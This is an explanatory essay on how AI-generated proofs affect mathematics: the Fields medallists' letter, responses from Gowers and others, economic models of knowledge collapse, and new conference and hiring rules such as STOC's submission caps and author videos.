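On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published an open letter, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists wrote that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new methods, which mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and teach. AI companies can now obtain the solution without that process. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They don't ask for a ban, and they say AI could speed up genuine study.

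In his earlier essay, Tao explains why goals that used to be achieved together may now be achieved separately. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He expects AI to make this worse because generative models are built to produce answers that look satisfactory, and because AI companies profit from achievements that are easy to advertise. The first reason is weaker once Lean has confirmed a proof, though people may still not understand the proof.

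Tao divides the work on a proof into five stages: finding it, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to accept and use it, and making it part of the standard theory. AI speeds up the early stages most. Suppose mathematicians can absorb 100 proofs a year and AI raises production from 80 to 1,000. Then 900 proofs a year go unabsorbed, and another good explainer is worth more than another proof. Tao calls this a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. Journals, hiring rules and prizes developed when proofs were scarce.

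He thinks better AI writing wouldn't entirely solve the problem. In a human proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows the reader where the difficulty is, and a very smooth text can hide it. As a young man he found Jean Bourgain's papers infuriating to read, but he learned Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through them.

Several critics reply that mathematicians created these incentives themselves. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, argues this in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that understanding matters more than results. But he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at what universities reward, since departments count papers and journals compete for results. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to demand reform.

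Gans adds that the Millennium prizes paid for solutions, not for the work of looking for them. People had studied the Navier–Stokes equations for well over a century, so he expects that most of the benefits of the search have already arrived. Mathematicians did not mourn when Grigori Perelman solved another Millennium problem in 2002.

The criticism of hiring and prizes is fair. The comparison with Perelman is less convincing, because his proof contained methods that other mathematicians spent years studying, so the proxy still worked. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao says that mathematicians used to let outcomes speak for themselves, which worked until people found a way to automate outcomes.

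If solutions are no longer a good proxy, mathematicians need another. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes giving original "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had. But explanations are harder to judge than proofs, and AI may also learn to write good explanations. Some mathematicians now describe theory-building as the part that matters and that AI can't yet do well. Juhász similarly warns that AI might soon get better at it.

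### Why Gowers did not sign

Gowers agrees with much of the letter, including its claim that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started with cubes and looked at the differences between them, then at the differences between those:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125 → 7, 19, 37, 61 → 12, 18, 24 → 6, 6

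Gowers noticed that taking repeated differences between consecutive nth powers always ends in a constant, n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This didn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. But when Gowers later studied the topic, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

He refused to sign mainly because the letter treats understanding as the primary goal and solving problems as a means to it. He thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He believes the subject has benefited from having both, though he is less sure about the future. He doesn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

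This disagreement affects how one describes the loss. An AI proof may be useful material for someone who mainly wants to understand the problem. But someone who wants to be the one to solve it loses that chance when AI solves it first, and hearing that solving was only ever a proxy is little comfort.

Gowers discloses that OpenAI gives him free and sometimes early access to its models but has never paid him. He also has a reason to resent the models. His group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people prove them, and the success of language models has removed one of the group's main motivations.

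### Whether it matters who finds the answer

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts in the other half of *Two responses* that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that standards of understanding have always changed. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than anyone can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. In his view, building on a computer-checked proof that nobody understands merely extends that practice.

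He compares mathematics to finding a ship's longitude, once a great scientific challenge with large rewards. Satellites now do it for everyone, and nobody misses the old difficulty. If famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, he says, that is a discovery too. The comparison suits results that people want to use, but it fits less well when everyone already believed the theorem and hoped a proof would explain why it was true.

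Juhász makes a moral case against reserving certain problems for people or banning AI from mathematics altogether, as some mathematicians want. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks using AI, but who refuse because they value the understanding they gain from experiments. He argues that excluding AI goes against the public good if mathematical problems matter to the public, and that if they don't, society may ask why it pays mathematicians to study them. Knowledge is a public good whoever finds it, and anyone can study and generalise a readable AI proof.

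This is a strong argument against reserving problems for people, but it has less force against the medallists, who didn't propose that. The cancer comparison also depends on the fact that a cure helps patients who don't understand it, whereas many theorems become useful only once someone understands them well enough to apply them. Juhász says education and sustaining the mathematical community are important too, but treats them as separate questions. The medallists would say they are connected, because training has depended on having problems left to solve.

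In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026), the mathematician Nestor Guillen borrows the view that a large model is a cultural technology, which gives people access to what others have learned, rather than an independent intelligence. On this view, an interesting new idea in a model's output is partly an achievement of the community whose work made it possible, so Guillen thinks his colleagues should be proud. He had drafted most of the essay before the September announcements, and saw support for his view when Buckmaster gave so much credit to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa for their earlier work on fluids.

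He separates the technology from the companies that sell it, and can imagine communities developing models for their own purposes. He deliberately sets aside funding, journals and training. This leaves a gap in his argument, because individual mathematicians still need jobs even if the whole community deserves the pride. A young mathematician can't list a share of the credit for a model's proof on a CV, even if the proof depended on their paper.

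### Economic models of the incentive to learn

Economists have also studied what happens to shared knowledge when AI saves people the effort of learning. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which good decisions need both general and specific knowledge. General knowledge, such as how diseases work, is shared by everyone. Specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a patient's symptoms, and is useless without general knowledge. Someone who makes an effort to learn gains specific knowledge and adds a little to the shared general knowledge.

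The part of a person's payoff that depends on effort e is

D × G(X) × G(Y) − e^α/α

Here X is the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of specific knowledge. G(X) and G(Y) are the chances that a guess with each precision is close enough, and D is the value of getting both right. The last term is the cost of effort, and α, which is greater than 1, sets how quickly it rises. AI raises Y directly. Without AI, effort that adds one unit of precision might raise G(Y) from 68% to 84%. If AI has already supplied three units, the same effort raises it only from 95% to 97%, so people make less effort.

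General knowledge then changes according to

next X = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + new contributions))

where Σ² measures how fast old knowledge becomes outdated. With X = 3 and Σ² = 0.05, for example, new contributions of 1 raise the stock to 3.33. With no contributions it falls to 2.61. A smaller stock makes specific knowledge less useful, which discourages effort further. Under some conditions this continues until general knowledge disappears, an outcome the economists call knowledge collapse.

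A stable collapse requires α below 1.25, which means that doubling one's effort raises the burden of a little extra effort by less than 19%. When effort is already low, halving the reward for it would then cut effort by about 94% or more. That seems an extreme response for people who enjoy mathematics or have a professional duty to keep learning. If α is higher, better AI can still shrink the stock of knowledge, but not to zero.

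The model also implies that society can be better off with less accurate AI. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. In the model, by contrast, better pooling of human knowledge always helps.

The basic version of the model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the weakest assumption, and in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) they give a simplified version that includes AI's own contribution. Suppose knowledge, on a scale of 0 to 100, loses a tenth of its value each year and human effort adds 6 points. Knowledge then settles at 60. If AI halves the human contribution, it settles at 30, but if AI also adds 4 points a year, it settles at 70. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a similar extension, in which knowledge no longer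 disappears completely but the same forces remain, as long as AI can't fully replace human effort.

AI clearly adds theorems to mathematics, but it adds usable general knowledge only if people can learn something from the proofs, which is the bottleneck Tao describes. In this model, the number of theorems AI proves is therefore a poor estimate of its contribution.

Nobody has measured the other crucial quantity, which is how much people cut back their effort when AI improves. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary between professions. The most relevant evidence they cite is that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public site for programming questions, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped working problems out, or they may have moved the same discussions into private chats. Robbins, in *Your LLM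 needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people in it can't pass on what they know. In mathematics, this leaves out supervisors and teachers.

The model also leaves out credit, so people in it gain nothing from contributing to general knowledge and ignore what they contribute. The academic bargain exists to prevent this by rewarding researchers for what they give to everyone else. The model therefore describes research better after that bargain has failed than while it works.

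*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) treats the choice between human and AI work as a game. Model collapse is the loss of quality that can occur when AI models train on AI output. If this effect is weak, everyone ends up using AI. If it is strong, some people keep doing human work, but only on tasks that pay well enough. The threshold is

min(b, 2h) − 2a

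where b is the benefit of the work, h the cost of doing it oneself and a the cost of using AI. With b = 4.5, h = 2 and a = 1.5, the threshold is 1. Formal mathematics may well fall below such a threshold, because Lean can remove wrong proofs before a model trains on them. If so, the need for fresh training data won't be enough to keep people proving theorems.

Other economic work looks at who gets paid. *Market Design for AI* (2026) models creators and an AI firm that trains on their work, and finds that creators invest too little. It also finds an "originality penalty", meaning that original work earns less, even though one would expect its scarcity to make it earn more. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes how the loss could spread through hiring. As AI output becomes harder to distinguish from deep human work, checking takes more effort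 than it seems to be worth, so institutions stop doing it. People who spent years learning a subject then compete on equal terms with people who didn't.

Pure mathematicians never earned much from selling theorems, so a failing market for original work may affect them less than it affects writers or programmers. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that as AI weakens market incentives, producing knowledge will depend more on other motives, but that AI may weaken those too. A mathematician may be happy to post a proof for colleagues to use, but hesitate if a company will train its next product on it.

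## How researchers and institutions have responded

Several of the arguments about incentives predict that people will share less once AI can learn from what they share and act on it. Researchers can check this prediction against counts of posts or papers for a few websites and conferences. Most of what is known about mathematicians' behaviour comes from individual accounts. Despite this limited evidence, conferences, journals and hiring committees have started changing their rules.

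### Questions that programmers stopped asking

The best measurements come from Stack Overflow. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared activity there with activity on sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less, because Stack Overflow activity could have fallen after ChatGPT's release for unrelated reasons. The comparison sites were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was still poor at mathematics.

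If posts fall from 100 to 96 on the comparison sites and from 100 to 72 on Stack Overflow, the relative fall is 1 − 72/96, or 25%. The actual relative fall over six months was about that size. The three researchers treat it as a lower bound on ChatGPT's effect, since some people on the comparison sites were presumably using ChatGPT too.

The researchers found no significant change in readers' votes on the remaining posts, which should have improved if ChatGPT had replaced only trivial questions. Experienced users cut back about as much as newcomers did. Posting fell more for the most widely used programming languages. Models were trained on the most text about those languages, so this fits the idea that people stopped posting because a model could answer their questions.

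Stack Overflow's decline continued, and the site's public data show roughly a quarter as many new questions in December 2024 as in November 2022. That figure has no comparison group, and activity had been shrinking for years before ChatGPT, so AI can't account for all of the drop. Repeating the original comparison would be hard now because models have become very good at mathematics, so the mathematics forums can no longer be used to estimate what would have happened without AI.

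Those forums may be losing questions because people don't want to be scolded for asking them. In *Navigating the AI Crisis*, the mathematician Aougab (2026) writes that MathOverflow, a site for research-level questions, has a reputation among younger people for scolding anyone who asks something too basic. He asks why they would put up with that when they could ask ChatGPT. This is one mathematician's opinion, but it would explain a fall in public questions even if nobody feared being scooped.

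The decline in questions on Stack Overflow is a poor guide to what researchers will do with their papers. People post questions there to get answers, which a model can now supply, but researchers publish theorems mainly for credit and readers, which a model can't supply. AI also makes papers quicker to write, so it could increase conference submissions even as it reduces questions on Stack Overflow. The parallel is closer for informal research exchanges, such as asking a colleague whether a lemma is known, but nobody counts those conversations.

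### Submissions to computer science conferences

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, received 1,665 submissions for 2027, according to its public list (STOC). The two previous editions had about 800 each, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*.

| Conference | 2026 edition | 2027 edition | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
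| STOC (theory) | about 800 | 1,665 | about 108% |
| ITCS (theory) | not given | not given | 66% |
| SODA (algorithms) | not given | not given | 50% |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 20,000 | 60,000 | 200% |

The STOC committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new rules. Even with the rules, it received slightly more than 1,600. STOC's doubling is more striking than ICLR's growth because STOC submissions had been flat, while ICLR, which received 12,000 submissions in 2025, was already growing quickly.

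These figures are evidence against a general retreat from publishing, at least in computer science, but some researchers could still be withholding work. If 5% of authors stopped submitting and the rest submitted twice as much, the total would still rise by 90%. Fear could even cause a rise, if it led people to rush out papers that they would once have spent another six months improving.

The total of 1,665 papers also doesn't show how many of them AI wrote. STOC requires authors to disclose any substantive use of AI in the paper itself, and the papers are public, so an outsider could go through them all and count the disclosures. That count would be better evidence than the total, though its accuracy would depend on what authors disclosed.

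A committee of 99 people is responsible for reviewing the papers. If each paper needs three readers, each member's share rises from about 24 papers to about 50, though members can pass some to outside reviewers.

### OpenAI's autumn catalogue

On 6 October 2026, a month before the STOC deadline, OpenAI released a catalogue of results from an unreleased model that had been run on about 4,000 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the catalogue originally held 722 papers in 372 groups. By mid-October it held 719 manuscripts in 372 "result families", according to EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026). OpenAI had released nearly as many manuscripts in a day as STOC used to receive in a year. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, the computer scientist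 Fortnow (2026) assigned 73 of them to theoretical computer science and another 50 to combinatorics.

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the 372 problems in full and special cases of another 27%. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. In notes that Fortnow quotes, OpenAI warns that some results without a Lean proof "could have issues". Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which further weakens the pattern that Gowers set out to explain in August.

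Each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each family cost between $1,000 and $11,000, far less than a doctoral student's annual salary.

Tao said in an interview that the release had disrupted some junior researchers' projects because people working on overlapping problems had no advance notice (EconoTimes). OpenAI had given a general warning two weeks earlier, when it announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. That announcement is little help to a student who needs to know whether their thesis problem is among them.

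A release covering hundreds of open problems plausibly affected some theses. But the evidence is a news report of an interview, which doesn't give the number of projects or describe what happened to them. A student might have lost a whole thesis or had to change one chapter. Tao is concerned because students and postdocs build expertise and show what they can do by working on moderately hard problems. He had looked at about ten of the papers and found a few of the ideas inventive, though he thought much of the collection was hard to understand.

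OpenAI says it followed advice from an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and it promises better citations and exposition in future releases. EconoTimes reports that it has also pledged $5 million to support mathematicians who review AI-generated research. If all of that went to this catalogue, it would be about $13,400 per family, probably several times the cost of finding the proofs. The money rewards people for understanding a result rather than for finding it first, which is the shift Tao has asked for. It also makes the reviewers partly dependent on the company whose work they review.

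### Reports of secrecy

*Open problems, open mathematics*, a guest post by Auffinger (2026) on Tao's blog, is the most direct account of changed behaviour. In the few weeks before he wrote it, colleagues had told him they would no longer post papers on arXiv. He had seen trainees rush papers online because they feared others could quickly carry out strategies outlined in earlier work. He had also begun advising his students to be extra careful about sharing work in progress.

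The number of papers would fall if colleagues stopped posting them, rise if trainees rushed, and stay the same if students said less over coffee. Auffinger thinks openness in informal conversation matters a great deal, since many discoveries have started with conversations in hallways and on hiking trails.

The evidence that mathematicians are withholding problems or publishing less because of AI is anecdotal. It consists of a few people's impressions from a period of weeks when people in the field were upset. Auffinger doesn't say how many colleagues he means, and someone who announces in September that they will stop posting may well post again in January. Huiberts similarly reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that junior researchers worry about being scooped and wonder whether to join what the essay calls a "gold rush" of machine-made proofs, but also gives no numbers.

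The signatures on the Leiden Declaration don't show how mathematicians as a whole have responded, because those who disagree with it don't sign. A survey of a random sample of mathematicians would be much more informative, particularly if it covered what they had held back in the past year rather than how they felt. Researchers could also follow a fixed group of authors who posted regularly before 2026 and count how many stop, or check whether papers now end with fewer open questions.

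Auffinger takes some hope from biology, where competition and secrecy are more common. Under the Bermuda Principles, laboratories in the Human Genome Project agreed to release DNA sequences quickly. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement aimed to ensure that data producers got credit, and it set out responsibilities for funding agencies as well as researchers. Auffinger says he doesn't know what the equivalent would be for mathematics. One difficulty is that genome sequencing is expensive, so funders can attach conditions to it, while a mathematician with a half-formed idea may need no grant and can keep the idea private without breaking any agreement.

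### Limits on how much people can submit

STOC now allows each author at most five submissions. Other fields have also introduced limits. American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) introduces one on the grounds that AI has made many of the tasks in writing a paper easier, including reviewing literature and collecting online data. The machine-learning conference ICLR allows 20 papers per author, but only one for people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a neighbouring field. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, allows 25. It also limits each author to one paper whose authors all lack the publication record required of reviewers.

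A cap on papers per author gives prolific authors a reason to choose their best work, but it doesn't limit the growth in submissions that comes from having more authors. If 400 newcomers each submit two AI-assisted papers to STOC, submissions rise by 800 and nobody comes near the limit. ICLR's rule would cut those 800 papers to 400. CVPR's rule would do the same for newcomers working alone, but they could submit more by finding an experienced co-author, so it favours people with connections. These rules would restrict professors less than amateurs such as Liam Price, who got the proof of Erdős problem #1196 from a single prompt.

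Submissions to ICLR tripled the year its new limits took effect. They might have grown even more without the limits, but a limit of 20 papers can't hold down the total when so many people have access to the same tools.

STOC also made submissions public and ended anonymity. Every paper must be on arXiv before the deadline, in a version identical to the submitted one (STOC). The committee wants authors to stand behind their work and to send finished papers instead of drafts. Public papers also let reviewers use AI tools without breaching confidentiality. For an author worried about being scooped, the rule provides a public record of who had the result and when, but it also lets anyone start building on the paper with AI months before the committee decides whether to accept it. Any researchers who have decided to stop posting on arXiv can't submit to STOC unless they obtain an exception.

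### Making authors explain their results

The other new STOC requirement is a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the work. The committee says AI now lets people produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or knowing why anyone cares about it, and that such authors would give useless talks. STOC presents the video as an aid and says the paper is still the main thing under review. But its *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits, though reviewers don't have to watch the video.

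The video requirement favours people who can explain their work, and it means each extra paper takes some human time. However, it is a weaker test than it looks, because authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the presentation, and somebody with a good script can talk for 20 minutes about a proof they half understand. The committee was worried about speakers who can't answer basic questions, but viewers can't question the speaker in a recording. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or six to eight hours for each committee member.

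Tao's more demanding rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it with proper attribution. Tao would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. The attribution requirement matters because AI systems often leave out where the ideas in an argument came from, and authors can't credit sources they don't know.

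Under Tao's rule, Price couldn't have published the model's raw output on Problem #1196 as a paper, while the later paper by Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues would pass easily. But the experts could write their paper only because the raw proof was already public. The rule therefore makes sense for journals and conferences, but it would do harm if applied to every website where someone might post a proof. People need somewhere to post correct proofs that nobody can explain yet. Tao lists a registry of computer-checked proofs among the new projects he finds useful, along with *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed journal of recorded research talks.

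A stronger objection is that some unexplained theorems are useful. Mathematicians could rely on a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if its discoverer couldn't explain it well. Tao could answer that people may use a registered proof while journals withhold credit until someone explains it. This would also preserve a reward for explaining proofs, which Spielman and Bessis fear is disappearing.

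### Judging people by three papers

*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) includes a statement in which a group of theory faculty make two recommendations to hiring committees. The first is to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. The second is to test how thoroughly candidates understand those works, for example with a talk at the blackboard.

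The date serves much the same purpose as a training cutoff in a test of a model. Work from before July 2026 is better evidence of what a person can do unaided, so the committee may consider all of it, but only three later papers. A candidate with 12 earlier papers and ten later ones can submit 15, while someone who began publishing in August 2026 can submit at most three. The rule is harder on new researchers, though older candidates also had more papers to show under the old system.

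Huiberts says that Britain's national evaluation of universities and the main German and Dutch research funders already consider only a few publications per person, and that the European Research Council allows up to ten. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. Under a three-paper limit, a fourth paper helps a candidate only if it is better than one of the other three, which discourages people from splitting one result into several papers.

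Judging candidates on only three papers doesn't entirely remove the reward for volume. Suppose the quality of a candidate's papers is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the candidate submits the best three. Those three will average about 67 if chosen from five papers and about 94 if chosen from 30. Someone who uses AI to produce 30 papers therefore still has an advantage, even if the papers are no better on average than anyone else's. Testing candidates' understanding of the papers they submit reduces this advantage only a little, because they have to master three papers and can ignore the other 27.

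Most other ways of finding out what a person contributed are becoming less reliable. Theorists list authors alphabetically, so author order has never shown who did what. Fortnow expects people to word their AI disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once committees use them to judge candidates. Recommendation letters were already too positive, and AI now seems to write many of them. He suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their papers and what they contributed, though he suspects departments would be uncomfortable with this. He also asks whether committees will end up rewarding good prompting and access to more expensive models. When he was a department chair, he asked applicants to send a single paper, and he isn't sure that anyone always read it.

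### Subtracting what AI can reproduce

If disclosures are unreliable, a committee could try to judge papers without them. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes evaluating a paper as a human contribution by subtracting every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. The remainder might include the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept, the organisation of a theory, or responsibility for its correctness.

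An advantage of the proposal is that nobody needs to know who used AI. Guo points out that readers can't reliably detect hidden AI use from writing style, so the same baseline should apply to every paper. Authors would have less reason to lie, since admitting that a model did a routine calculation wouldn't count against them. The proposal would also give more credit for good definitions, which Bessis says mathematicians have always undervalued.

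The lattice theory problem from First Proof's second round is an unusually clear example because its contributors had to find the statement as well as prove it, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro only had to prove it. Under Guo's rule, the contributors keep credit for the statement but get none for the proof. That seems defensible, and it matches Litt's view that working out what a lemma should state is often the harder part. None of the four systems solved the metric geometry problem in the same round, so its contributor would keep credit for the proof as well.

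The trouble is that the answer changes with the model.

| Model used as the baseline | Can it prove the lattice result? | What the authors keep credit for |
|---|---|---|
| A typical model from 2024 | Presumably not | The statement and the proof |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, spring 2026 | Yes, for $11 | The statement |
| A later model trained on the published solution | Very likely, perhaps from memory | The statement at most |

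The authors did the same work in all three rows. Under Guo's rule, a mathematician who finished a proof in March could get full credit, while another who finished a similar one in May, after a new model came out, could get none. This goes further than the long-standing practice of priority, which Guo's defenders could cite as a precedent. A person who proves a theorem a week after someone else gets little credit because a proof already exists, but Guo's rule can deny credit even when nobody has asked a model for the proof.

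The last row is worse because publishing an original argument would make its author lose credit for it. Once the argument enters the training data, the next model can reproduce it, and a committee that tests the paper with that model concludes that the author contributed nothing original. This would be more likely for better-known arguments. A fair version of the rule would need a model without web access that finished training before the paper or any talk about it appeared. But committees judge work that is several years old, and companies may have retired the right model by then.

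Even with the right model, somebody has to decide what "can reproduce" means. If a model finds a proof in 5% of attempts, it has about an even chance of finding it at least once in 14 attempts and about a 95% chance in 59. It is just as unclear which tools count as "standard". ProofCouncil solved problems that ChatGPT alone didn't, but at a much higher cost. A result it could prove would count against the author only at a department that could afford such a system.

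The result also depends on what the tester tells the model. The model would probably reproduce very little of a paper if given only the title of a research area, but it might reproduce nearly everything if given the exact theorem and the key definition. A committee could use Gowers's hints to record how much of the paper's content the model had to be given before it could finish the rest, and credit the author for that part. This would take a specialist some time for each paper, so it might work for a shortlisted candidate's three papers but hardly for 1,665 submissions.

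Applied loosely, the rule is still good advice for people choosing what to work on. Aougab tells students to learn which calculations experts now expect AI to do, because colleagues may soon give little credit for them. He still sees a reason for students to do such calculations, and compares them to integrals, which universities kept teaching after software could solve them because the practice helped people develop as mathematicians. Much of a doctoral student's early work is of this kind, and the rule would give it no value if applied strictly.
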